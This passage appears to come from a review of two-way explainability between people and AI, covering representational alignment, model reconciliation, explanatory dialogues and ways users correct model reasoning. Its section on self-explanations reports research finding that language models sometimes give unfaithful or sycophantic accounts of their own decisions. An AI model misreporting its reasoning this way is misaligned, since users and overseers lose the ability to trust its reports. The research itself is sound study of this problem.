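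Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues extended this approach in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025). They suspected that vision models capture fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, better than broad similarities, such as dogs and fish both being animals. In one model, the representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

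The researchers first fitted a linear transformation to one large vision model so that it reproduced the THINGS answers, including how uncertain people were likely to be about each triplet. This "teacher" reached 61.7% accuracy. They then used it to sort ImageNet photographs into clusters and drew ten million triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another. Finally, they trained several other vision models to reproduce the teacher's answers to these triplets, expressed as probabilities.

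To test the result, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people, a figure reported in an earlier version of the paper (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024). On triplets from broadly different categories, the models matched people's majority answer 36% to 57% of the time before training and 66% to 69% after. On fine distinctions, most models matched it 46% to 58% of the time before training, and the trained models did so 59% to 63% of the time.

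The corresponding figure for people on the broad triplets was 62%, lower than for the trained models. This can happen because the researchers compared each person's answer with the majority answer of the others, and a model that has learned the typical answer can match the majority more often than an individual with views of their own.

The models also became uncertain in more of the cases where people were uncertain. On the broad triplets, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and how long people took to answer was between −0.01 and 0.18 before the change and between 0.48 and 0.51 after it. The models' representations of lizards moved closer to those of other animals. Accuracy also improved in 32 of 40 comparisons on a different task, classifying pictures after seeing one example of each class.

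A later test supports the main finding. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine of these trained models with their originals and found that accuracy in predicting people's odd-one-out choices rose from 48.0% to 57.9%. The benefits for other tasks are less certain. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work in which aligning models with human similarity judgments helped them retrieve images but could hurt some kinds of classification.

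In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026), researchers gave a language model similar training, using people's ratings of how strongly words relate to the senses and to bodily actions. The average similarity between the model's ratings and people's rose from 0.16 to 0.41. Training in a question-and-answer format produced hardly any gain, so the format seems to matter.

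Comparing ratings one by one can also overstate agreement. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared how people and language models rated sentences, including sarcasm and slang. The models' ratings correlated fairly well with people's, but the correlation was substantially lower under RSA, which compares the relations between sentences.

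### Whose representation is it?

Muttenthaler's models learned from thousands of people at once, but the mail user wants the assistant to learn what one person means by "urgent".

People's concepts differ a lot, even for ordinary animals. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,799 people online and asked half of them to compare animals, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin, and the other half to compare politicians. Each question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they weren't answering at random. Yet two people picked at random agreed only half the time, as often as if they had each tossed a coin. Using a statistical model that allowed for inconsistent answers, the researchers still found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept among about 100 people. Participants also overestimated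 how many others would agree with them, so a user may not think to explain a word whose meaning seems obvious.

In *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to fit models to individuals. Eight people each spent up to 45 minutes arranging the same 100 photographs inside a circle, with similar ones close together. The researchers started with DreamSim, a model of how people in general judge visual similarity. For each person, they adjusted the weight of each of the model's 1,792 features, then tested the adjusted model on photographs they had held back.

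The general model's correlation with each person's judgements averaged 0.245. The personalised versions averaged 0.314, and the correlation rose for all eight people. The researchers then used both kinds of model to retrain networks that predict a person's brain activity from a picture. These networks' correlation with the person's judgements averaged 0.192 before retraining, 0.287 after training on general similarities and 0.377 after training on personalised ones. However, the personalised networks predicted brain activity about 9% less accurately.

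Only the personalised networks reproduced the differences between people. If two participants had arranged the photographs similarly, their personalised networks tended to be similar too. General training produced no such relationship, although it brought the networks closer to the participants' judgements on average. Eight people is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a model's average score can improve a good deal while the model still misses what is particular to each user.

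### The same answer for different reasons

Researchers can inspect a network's activations, but they have to infer a person's representation from behaviour. Brain scans don't remove this difficulty. In the study by Chong and colleagues, the similarity of a person's brain responses to two photographs had a correlation of only 0.146 with that person's judgements of how similar the photographs were.

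Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used more than a single score to compare people with VGG-16, an older image classifier popular in neuroscience. From people's THINGS answers and the network's simulated answers, they derived separate lists of properties that predicted the choices, 68 for people and 70 for the network. The overall similarity patterns correlated at 0.55.

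Most of the human properties concerned meaning, such as being food or an animal. The network's properties were more often visual, such as being round or green, or a mixture of visual features and meaning. A network property that looked like "animal" was also strong for cages and mesh, and weak for some animals. In a sizable fraction of triplets, the person and the network made the same choice based on different properties. Four other networks also relied more on visual properties than people did, though the bias was smaller in CLIP, which learned from images with text descriptions.

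Two simple networks can give the same answers but represent their inputs differently. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂. An input x produces the internal representation h = W₁x, and the output is W₂h. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output unchanged because Q⁻¹ undoes Q, but the internal representation becomes Qh.

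If Q is a rotation, all distances and the RSA score stay the same. If Q stretches some directions more than others, the distances change, and the RSA score can change with them although every answer is identical. Braun and colleagues even arranged a network's internal representations in the shape of an elephant without affecting its output. Networks with the same representations can also compute different things. Neither a low nor a high RSA score therefore proves how well the mail assistant will sort.

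RSA is more informative about some networks than others. The training data completely determine the pattern of similarities in networks that solve the task with the smallest possible weights. Braun and colleagues also found that networks whose answers are robust to small random changes in their weights must use representations specific to the task. Simulations with nonlinear networks supported these findings.

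### When a shared word has a shared meaning

RSA compares whole arrangements of items and doesn't check which items each side applies a word to. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines concepts as aligned when a name means the same thing to the person and the AI. The human concepts are those of a particular person, since a doctor and a patient may need different vocabularies.

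They illustrate the definition with a set of knobs. Each knob controls one of the person's concepts, such as the colour or shape of an object, and a display shows the machine's internal values. The person turns one knob at a time and watches the display. Two conditions have to hold:

- **No mixing:** each machine concept responds to only one of the person's concepts. If that knob stays still, turning the others has no effect on it.
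- **A consistent direction:** as the matching knob turns up, the machine's value on average always rises or always falls.

In symbols, Mⱼ = μⱼ(Gπ(ⱼ), Nⱼ). The machine's concept Mⱼ depends only on its matching human concept Gπ(ⱼ) and on random noise Nⱼ, and the function μⱼ must be monotonic on average. This basic version applies to concepts that can vary independently. Marconato and colleagues extend it to concepts that influence one another.

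For the mail assistant, one knob would control whether someone is waiting and another whether the message contains "ASAP". A tester can write four versions of a message to cover every combination. If adding "ASAP" raises the assistant's "urgent" value when nobody is waiting, that value partly reflects something the user doesn't mean by "urgent". The tester should also check that the value rises when someone is waiting, because a value that always fell would also satisfy the definition.

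Ordinary accuracy tests can miss such mixing. Marconato and colleagues describe a model that learned to recognise the shape and size of small figures in the middle of a picture. When the figures appeared near the corners, the values meant to encode only shape and size also revealed position.

The definition is demanding in practice. Nobody has a complete list of a user's concepts, and some concepts are hard to vary separately. For example, it is difficult to write a convincing message in which someone begs for an answer but isn't waiting for one.

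### Predicting the AI's answers

Forward simulation reverses the test by asking the person to predict what the AI will do. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) base a formal definition of interpretability on this idea in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. A model is fully interpretable to a person if, for every input, translating the model's answer into human terms gives the same result as translating the input into human terms and letting the person work out the answer.

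Nobody can check every input, since even a 10-by-10 image of black and white pixels has more than 10³⁰ possible versions. Success on a sample doesn't guarantee success on the rest. Barbiero and colleagues show that checking becomes manageable if a small set of concepts contains everything relevant to the decision and both sides apply those concepts to the same things. Forward simulation then depends on the agreement about meaning that Marconato and colleagues define.

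A user can predict an AI without sharing its concepts. A user who knows that the assistant relies on "ASAP" may predict every label and disagree with half of them. A user who knows nothing about the assistant will also predict it well whenever it happens to agree with them, just by giving their own answer. A useful test therefore needs messages that would get different labels under the user's concept and the assistant's. It should also compare the user's accuracy with that of always predicting "not urgent", which will be right about most mail.

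### Agreement and truth

None of these measures tests whether a shared representation is correct. If a person and a machine both group the bat with the birds, their RSA score rises, and the person will correctly predict the machine's mistake. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgements contain flaws and contradictions that a technical system shouldn't always copy.

Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal a systematic error. Khaous and Wisniewski give the example of a program that measures the resonances of the vocal tract to locate each vowel. If it consistently places a resonance an octave away from its true value, the same mistake appears in both halves of the data, so the results look reliable. To find the error, someone has to compare the result with evidence that doesn't come from either side, such as the bat's anatomy.

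## How can an AI fit its explanations to a particular user?

To fit an explanation to a user, an AI needs some idea of what that user already believes. In model reconciliation, the AI corrects beliefs it already knows the user holds, while in an explanatory dialogue it finds out what the user has understood as they talk. Language models make such dialogues easy to build, but it is less clear whether what they tell users about themselves is true.

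### The smallest correction that explains a plan

Suppose the rescue robot chooses route B, which takes 8 minutes, although its commander's map shows a route A that takes only 5. The robot has learned three facts that the commander doesn't know: debris blocks route A, a fallen wall has opened a new route C that would take 6 minutes, and route C is filled with smoke, so the robot can't use it.

The robot could report all three facts, but "A is blocked" is enough for its choice to make sense to the commander. The table lists every possible report and the route that would look best to the commander after hearing it.

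| What the robot reports | Best route on the commander's updated map |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A (5) |
| C has opened | A (5) |
| C is full of smoke | A (5) |
| C has opened and is full of smoke | A (5) |
| A is blocked | B (8) |
| A is blocked, and C has opened | C (6) |
| A is blocked, and C is full of smoke | B (8) |
| All three facts | B (8) |

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turned this into a search problem. In simplified notation, the robot looks for the smallest set of corrections E for which

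cost(π, H + E) = min cost(π′, H + E), taken over all plans π′

Here π is the robot's plan, H is the human's model, and H + E is that model after the corrections. The right-hand side is the lowest cost of any plan the human could then think of. Every correction has to agree with the robot's model, so the robot may leave facts out but can't invent any.

The search starts from the human's model and adds corrections until the robot's plan is the best one. Three differences between the models give only 8 sets of corrections, but 20 give more than a million, and the robot may have to work out the best plan again for each set it tries. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a faster version that replaces this replanning with simpler checks, such as whether the plan the human expected would now fail, but it no longer guarantees that the robot's plan will look best.

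The table also shows a weakness of the shortest explanation. If the robot reports only that A is blocked, and the commander later hears from someone else that C has opened, choosing B looks like a mistake again. A "monotonic" explanation avoids this by staying valid whatever else the person later learns about the robot's model. The shortest monotonic explanation here is that A is blocked and C is full of smoke, which adds one fact but may make a second conversation unnecessary.

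The same thing can happen with facts about the robot itself. The 2017 paper describes a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. A user who doesn't know this will wonder why it tucks in its arm. "Moving requires a tucked arm" is enough to explain the plan until the user learns that the robot also has to lower its torso. Then the plan seems to lack a step, because the user doesn't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the torso.

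LIME explains a prediction with a small model that imitates the original. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that this is a special case of model reconciliation in which the AI treats the human's model as empty. LIME therefore gives the same explanation of why the mail assistant marked a message "urgent" to a user who already knows about "ASAP" and to one who believes that the assistant can tell who is waiting.

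In a follow-up, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the method on people in a mock rescue mission. Twenty-two people played the robot and justified 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's map. Those who could include as much as they liked mostly reported every difference between the two maps. Those who had to use as little information as possible mostly gave the same kind of minimal explanation as the algorithm.

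Another 27 people then played the commander and judged whether the robot's route was the best available. They gained 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. The great majority of those who asked for an explanation judged the route correctly, but the analysis covers only these people, so it doesn't show how well they would have done without one. When the robot's route was already the best one on their own map, people still asked for an explanation about a third of the time, perhaps because they weren't sure of their own planning.

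A robot can avoid explaining itself by doing what the commander expects, but in this study that made its plans much less efficient. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and took 2.5 corrections to explain. Plans that matched the commander's expectations needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. A compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction.

### When the AI doesn't know what the user believes

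All of this assumes the AI knows what the user believes. In the study, the robot had the commander's map. The 2017 paper explicitly assumes that the human's model is available in the same format as the robot's, and that the human can plan as well as the robot. A commander who knows A is blocked but adds up the costs incorrectly would need a different kind of help.

The basic method also treats all corrections as equally important. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), several explanations can tie for smallest, and users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. The robot then needs to know what the user cares about as well as what they believe.

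If the robot is unsure about some of the user's beliefs, it can look for an explanation that works for all the possibilities. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the commander hasn't heard about route C. "A is blocked" then has a 70% chance of making route B look best. Sreedharan and colleagues call this figure the robustness of an explanation. Adding that C is full of smoke raises it to 100%, because the explanation now works whether or not the commander knows about route C. The robot could also ask, "Have you heard about the new opening?", and leave out the smoke if the answer is no.

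Both solutions still require a list of the things the user might be wrong about, and just four uncertain facts allow 16 possible models of the user. A rescue robot's list might consist of changes to the building, but nobody could write down everything a user might believe about how the mail assistant sorts mail.

A language model may not need such a list if it works from the user's question. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, tried this with a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. If a user asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup, the question implies that the user thinks the robot can see one. A language model matches "greenish cup" to the robot's own label, "green_mug". It then checks whether the robot has information about this kind of object, whether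 the action is already possible, whether the robot has located the object in the room, and whether something else must happen first. The explanation reports whichever check accounts for the disagreement.

The user can also correct the robot. If the robot refuses an action because its model of the room lists the microwave as closed, the user can reply that it is open, and the robot updates the model. This works only for facts about the current scene, since teaching the robot a new object or skill often takes an expert.

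Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 short episodes, running each three times. Its explanations were right every time when the robot had failed to locate an object, and 79% of the time when an action had an unmet condition. Many of the remaining errors came from odd names in the robot's database. For example, it listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes took to mean an IKEA bag. Adding a small dictionary of such names raised the 79% to 92%. The same language model did much worse when it had only the camera image and a general description of the robot. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the explanations help the people who would use the robot.

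*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and has the human and the robot correct each other's models through conversation. The version in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes an experiment to test whether this makes both models more accurate. Both sides would start with incomplete but error-free models, so the experiment would not cover the harder case in which one side is confidently wrong and wrongly corrects the other.

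### Checking understanding during a conversation

Even a perfect model of the user's beliefs can go out of date as soon as the AI starts explaining, because the user may misunderstand the explanation. Human explainers deal with this by checking what the listener has understood (monitoring) and adjusting their help accordingly (scaffolding). *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, a study from the German research centre TRR 318, tested whether a language model can do the same.

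The study used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Participants talked to it for up to 15 minutes about the board game Quarto, the human sleep cycle or the formation of black holes. The researchers instructed the model to act as an explainer. For some participants, they also gave it definitions of monitoring and scaffolding and instructed it to use both. Of the 300 people who finished, they kept the 277 who had asked about their topic.

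With the longer instructions, the model asked more questions to check what people knew, and its replies averaged 12.0 sentences instead of 17.8. Participants sent more messages, 9.3 instead of 8.2, and did more of the explaining themselves. They also rated the model as more attentive to their understanding, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.7.

But they didn't understand the topic better. After the conversation, everyone judged 14 statements about the topic and answered five multiple-choice questions on applying what they had learned.

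| Average result | Simple instructions | Monitoring and scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Own rating of understanding before (out of 5) | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Own rating of understanding after (out of 5) | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Statements judged correctly | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Questions on applying the topic | 67.0% | 69.5% |

Neither difference in test scores was statistically significant. However, the averages may mask an effect, because more people did very well and more did badly with the longer instructions. The researchers suspect that the model helped motivated people but failed to engage the others.

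The model seems to have been better at asking questions than at using the answers. To measure scaffolding, the researchers checked whether its explanations became easier to read after someone signalled that they hadn't understood. A standard index of reading difficulty fell by about 10% for sleep and black holes, but more than doubled for Quarto. These figures come from only 14 exchanges, two of them about Quarto, so they are weak evidence for anything beyond the model being inconsistent. The transcripts also suggest that it used answers poorly. It often asked people whether they wanted to know more about some subtopic, which left them to work out for themselves what they were missing.

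The researchers blame the model rather than the idea of explaining jointly, since earlier tutoring studies found that adapting to the learner helped. That is plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish between these two causes. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a newer model might track understanding better. The topics also had nothing to do with the model itself, and a system that explains sleep well won't necessarily explain its own decisions well.

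Evidence from everyday use is more favourable but harder to interpret. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) looked at conversations in six kinds of task. In all six, the odds that a user contributed some of their own thinking at least once were higher, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, in conversations where the model gave scaffolded help instead of just giving a result. The analysis adjusted for how users had framed their requests, but people who want to learn may still invite such help, so the help may not be what made them think.

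Many users may not want a dialogue. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) points out that tests of AI tutors assume a sustained exchange with a student, while people working on their own often rewrite their request until the output suits them. An assistant that answers every request with a checking question would annoy them. The mail user who asks why a message got its label probably wants one sentence, with the option to ask for more.

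### Agentic interpretability

Interpretability is the study of how AI models work, usually by examining their internals without the models' help. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes agentic interpretability, in which the AI actively helps the user understand it over several turns of conversation. The AI does this by building and using a mental model of the user, which in turn helps the user build a better mental model of the AI.

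The definition has three components:

- **Proactive assistance:** the AI takes the initiative, for instance by offering a clarification that nobody asked for.
- **Multi-turn interaction:** understanding builds up through questions, answers and corrections.
- **A mutual mental model:** the AI keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and the user's picture of the AI improves as well.

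An AI's picture of its user can be explicit, such as an organised record of what the user has grasped, or implicit in how it uses earlier messages. Kim and colleagues argue that without such a picture, an AI could only guess what the user needs, or say far too much in the hope of covering it. They also warn that the picture can influence the AI's behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

One of the paper's examples is a model trained on the whole history of a software project, which could point out patterns that the project's developers had overlooked. The paper also expresses the hope that conversations with an AI could teach people concepts that only the machine has. These examples are hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiment.

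Testing such a method would be difficult. Anyone can run LIME twice on the same message and compare the results, but an explanation given in conversation depends on the user's replies, so two people who use the same system get different explanations. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". It makes results hard to reproduce and obscures whether a good outcome was due to the method, the model or an unusually perceptive user.

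They suggest having language models play the user during development, then testing whether real people can predict the AI's behaviour on new cases or get it to behave more as they want. Researchers on teaching face much the same problem and deal with it by comparing groups of students, as the TRR 318 study did with its two sets of instructions. The problem therefore looks solvable, but a fair test would need many people, so that their differences average out, and a comparison group that talked to the same AI without the user model.

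Kim and colleagues also admit that the approach may sacrifice completeness. A conversation about why the mail assistant promoted a shop's message may never reveal that it ignores messages in Spanish, if neither side brings it up. For safety-critical uses, and for models that might not cooperate, they think it is better to inspect the internals directly. Another objection is that a conversation leaves nothing for other people to examine, whereas they can share and criticise a saliency map. To address this, Kim and colleagues suggest having the model write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting.

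Perhaps the most serious difficulty is that models often can't accurately explain why they behave as they do. Kim and colleagues compare them to native speakers who form perfect sentences but can't state the rules of grammar, and hope that a user and a model can discover the reasons together by testing hypothetical cases. Researchers could also change the model's internals during the conversation and check whether its explanations still fit.

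### Can users believe a language model's account of itself?

A language model can give a fluent reason for almost any answer, even if it reached the answer in some other way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls such self-explanations "questionably faithful", partly because models may give misleading accounts out of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

This risk probably grows when the AI adapts to its user, because an explanation that fits the user's beliefs can easily become one that flatters them. Model reconciliation limits the risk by requiring every correction to match the robot's own model. The wheelchair robot keeps much of this protection because its language model looks up the reasons in the robot's records. A chatbot that explains its own answer has no such records.

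Many earlier tests of faithfulness tried to trick a model into a wrong answer and checked whether its explanation mentioned the trick. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that better models fall for fewer tricks, leaving these tests less to measure. They instead used a version of forward simulation in which other language models made the predictions.

In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model sees the description and the decision, and predicts what the first model will decide about a similar patient who differs in at most two details, such as age. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. A faithful explanation should make the prediction more accurate.

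The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 6/20, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a gain of 11% to 37%. The smallest models did worst, but among the commercial models larger ones weren't clearly better.

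The researchers compared the models' own explanations of a diagnosis with ones written by other models that had given the same answer, to check whether any sensible explanation would help just as much. The models' own explanations helped more, even when the other model was stronger. This is the best evidence here that a self-explanation contains some information about the model that an outsider would lack.

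However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them. For most of the leading models, the figure was 6% to 8%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It didn't swerve, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Hidden prejudice doesn't seem to be the main cause of such cases, though. When models predicted people's income, their explanations misled more often if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age.

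Some of these failures may also be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that a language model can give different answers to the same question, so a single run is weak evidence. Mayne and colleagues collected one answer per case, and a model that alternates between two answers will sometimes contradict an accurate explanation. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers worse, so the explanation may accompany an answer the model would not otherwise have given.

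So far, explanations have helped people much less than they have helped other models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question, such as whether all birds fly, and predicted its answer to a variation, such as whether some birds fly. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, roughly 15 more right answers out of 700. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

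When language models did the same task, explanations raised a stronger model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and a weaker model's by about 30. The language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. A method could therefore look excellent in tests that use language models in place of users, as Kim and colleagues suggest doing, yet help people very little.

The volunteers' comments help explain the small gain. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition they didn't mention. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct guess. The sample was small, and explanations from models newer than GPT-4 may help people more. But the rise in confidence is worrying, since users who feel they understand an AI have less reason to test it.

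In both studies, participants all read the same finished explanation and could not ask questions. A user who can ask might get the missing rule with a question like "Would you still have marked this urgent without the word 'ASAP'?" The assistant's answer would be another self-explanation, but the user can check it by deleting the word and rerunning the message a few times.

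## How can users tell an AI what they mean?

Once the mail user has confirmed that the assistant relies on "ASAP", they have to tell it what to rely on instead. There are many ways to do this, and some give the assistant much more information than others.

### What people can supply

Dix and colleagues list the kinds of input that people can give an AI system. Applied to the mail assistant, the list looks roughly like this:

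| Input | What the mail user might do | What the assistant still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Move a message to the "urgent" folder | What makes it urgent |
| Label | Say whether a message the assistant picked is urgent | What makes it urgent |
| Rating | Give today's sorting two stars | Which messages were wrong, and why |
| Observed behaviour | Open some messages before others | Whether "opened first" means "urgent" |
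| Verdict on a rule | Reject the rule that "ASAP" means urgent | Which rule should replace it |
| Edited rule | Limit the rule to messages from colleagues | Whether the new rule misses anything |
| Relevant feature | Point to a message's last sentence as the reason | What matters about that sentence |
| Importance weights | Give the last sentence 0.8 and the sender 0.2 | Whether the weights suit other messages |
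| Intermediate concept | Tag a message "someone is waiting" | How to recognise waiting in new messages |
| Free text | Write "by urgent I mean that someone is waiting for me" | What counts as waiting |

The last four are explanations in the full sense, because they give the reason for a judgement. People can also accept, reject or correct the AI's own explanations.

A database tool called Query-by-Browsing shows what a reason adds to a label. The user marks some records in a list as wanted and others as unwanted, and the program works out a database query that fits. In one example, the user wants Mary O'Hara, a cleaner who earns 5,670, but not Janet Davies, who works in accounts and earns 16,000. These two labels fit a search for cleaners, for people on low pay or for Mary herself. If the user also clicks on Mary's salary, the program learns that she was chosen for her salary, which rules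 out the other two readings. The user could also specify that the salary is small, or that it is below 10,000.

*Query-by-Browsing has user explanations* (Dix, 2025) describes a working program that lets users tell it which columns matter. The program builds its query as a decision tree, starting at the top and repeatedly choosing the column that best separates wanted records from unwanted ones. If the user marks a whole column as important, the program multiplies that column's score, and if the user marks it "ignore", the program leaves it out.

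A mark on a single cell has a more local effect. At each point in the tree, the program adjusts the column's score according to the share of records there that carry such marks. One marked record makes little difference among the many at the top, but it can decide which column the program uses further down, where only a few records remain. In one case, the program stopped building its query around the name "Tom" once the user marked that cell as unimportant. Dix notes that the program can't always follow such marks.

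### Penalising the wrong reasons

The simplest way to correct an AI's reason is to change it by hand. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) describes EluciDebug, a mail classifier from 2015 that shows which words it uses to tell work mail from personal mail and how much each one counts. Users can raise or lower these weights, so someone who thought "ASAP" counted too much could lower its weight. EluciDebug helped people understand the classifier and adapt it to their needs more quickly.

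This works because the classifier has a separate weight for each word. In a neural network, the influence of a word is spread over many parameters, so there is no single number for the user to change. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, instead made the user's objection part of the training. Training adjusts a network to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and they used this loss:

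L = −Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, which compares the true label y with the predicted probability ŷ for each example n and class k. The second term penalises the network for relying on features that a person has marked as irrelevant. A is 1 where the person has marked feature d of example n and 0 elsewhere, and the derivative measures how much a small change in that feature would alter the prediction. The third term, also standard, keeps the network's parameters θ small. The two λs set how much the second and third terms count.

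Suppose the mail assistant adds up a weight for each word. Its sensitivity to "ASAP" is the weight of that word, and the penalty is λ₁ times the weight squared. With λ₁ = 0.1, lowering the weight from 2.0 to 0.2 cuts the penalty from 0.4 to 0.004, a drop of 0.396. If the lower weight would raise the penalty for wrong answers by more than that, training will keep a larger weight despite the user's objection. Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty because people's marks may be imprecise.

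The researchers tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. During training, the shade of the patch indicated the digit, but in the test it was random. An ordinary network got only 55% of the test pictures right, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without patches. After the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, accuracy rose to about 96%.

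Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, turned this kind of correction into a repeated exchange, which they called explanatory interactive learning. The system picks a case that it expects to learn from, predicts the label and explains the prediction with LIME. What the user does next depends on the result:

- **Right for the right reasons:** the user does nothing.
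- **Wrong for the wrong reasons:** the user supplies the correct label.
- **Right for the wrong reasons:** the user marks the parts of the explanation that shouldn't matter.

In the last case, the system copies the example, changes the marked part and keeps the label. Suppose the assistant correctly labels "Please confirm ASAP, I can't book until you do" as urgent, but because of "ASAP". The system could add copies that replace "ASAP" with "today" or "when you can", all labelled urgent. After training on these, the assistant should rely less on "ASAP". The shop's message falls under the second case, so the user would supply only a label, even though the assistant's reason is just as wrong.

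Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised accuracy from 48% to 82% on pictures of clothing with similar misleading patches. With more copies, accuracy slightly exceeded the 85% reached with the penalty of Ross and colleagues. But the corrections came from a simulated user that never made mistakes and commented on every picture.

More recent results are less encouraging. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three misleading clues: a coloured square in the corner, a background that tended to go with the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole picture. They then compared several ways of correcting the model with an outline of the garment.

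Methods that acted on the explanation itself, such as penalising any highlighting outside the garment, raised the share of highlighting that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on pictures with random clues by at most 1.6 points. Training the model on extra copies of the pictures that showed only the garment raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This worked best against squares and backgrounds, which are removed when the garment is cut out, and less well against the tint, which also covers the garment.

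This is a serious problem for two-way explainability, because a user who sees the corrected explanation will assume the correction worked. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) found much the same with medical images. Guidance moved the models' explanations onto the regions people had marked, but its effect on classification was mixed.

Dembinsky and colleagues also checked the models' behaviour directly by showing them only the garment or only the misleading clue. The mail user can do the same with test messages that contain either "ASAP" or a sign that someone is waiting, but not both.

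Penalising a model for using one cue also doesn't show it what to use instead. An assistant penalised for relying on "ASAP" might switch to "today only" or exclamation marks. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that penalising wrong reasons doesn't necessarily teach the right ones, and that people can give the right reason more easily than they can list every mistake a model might make.

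### Correcting the concepts in between

A concept bottleneck model lets the user correct the AI using concepts such as "someone is waiting". The model first estimates which concepts from a fixed list are present in its input, then bases its answer only on those estimates. The user can correct the estimates, and the model recalculates its answer from the corrected list.

Suppose the mail assistant adds 3 points if someone is waiting and 1 point if the wording is pushy, subtracts 2 for advertising, and calls a message urgent at 2 points or more. It misses that the colleague with the contract is waiting, so the message gets 0 points. When the user switches on "someone is waiting", the score becomes 3 and the message becomes urgent. This changes only one decision, and the assistant will make the same mistake with the next such message unless it also learns from the correction.

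Correcting the concepts a model uses can make it much more accurate if the corrections are perfect. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested this on ImageNet by changing the model's concepts to match the correct labels. Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. The corrections fixed 41.08% of the model's errors but made 2.67% of its right answers wrong. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) used a model that first describes a picture in words. Adding one concept to the description raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. But the added concept came from the picture's correct class, so whoever chose it already had to know the answer.

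Real users get less out of such corrections. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 363 people to judge whether emails were fraudulent and 342 others to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten cases, and the AI was right about eight of them. People's average accuracy depended on the help they received:

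| Help from the AI | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
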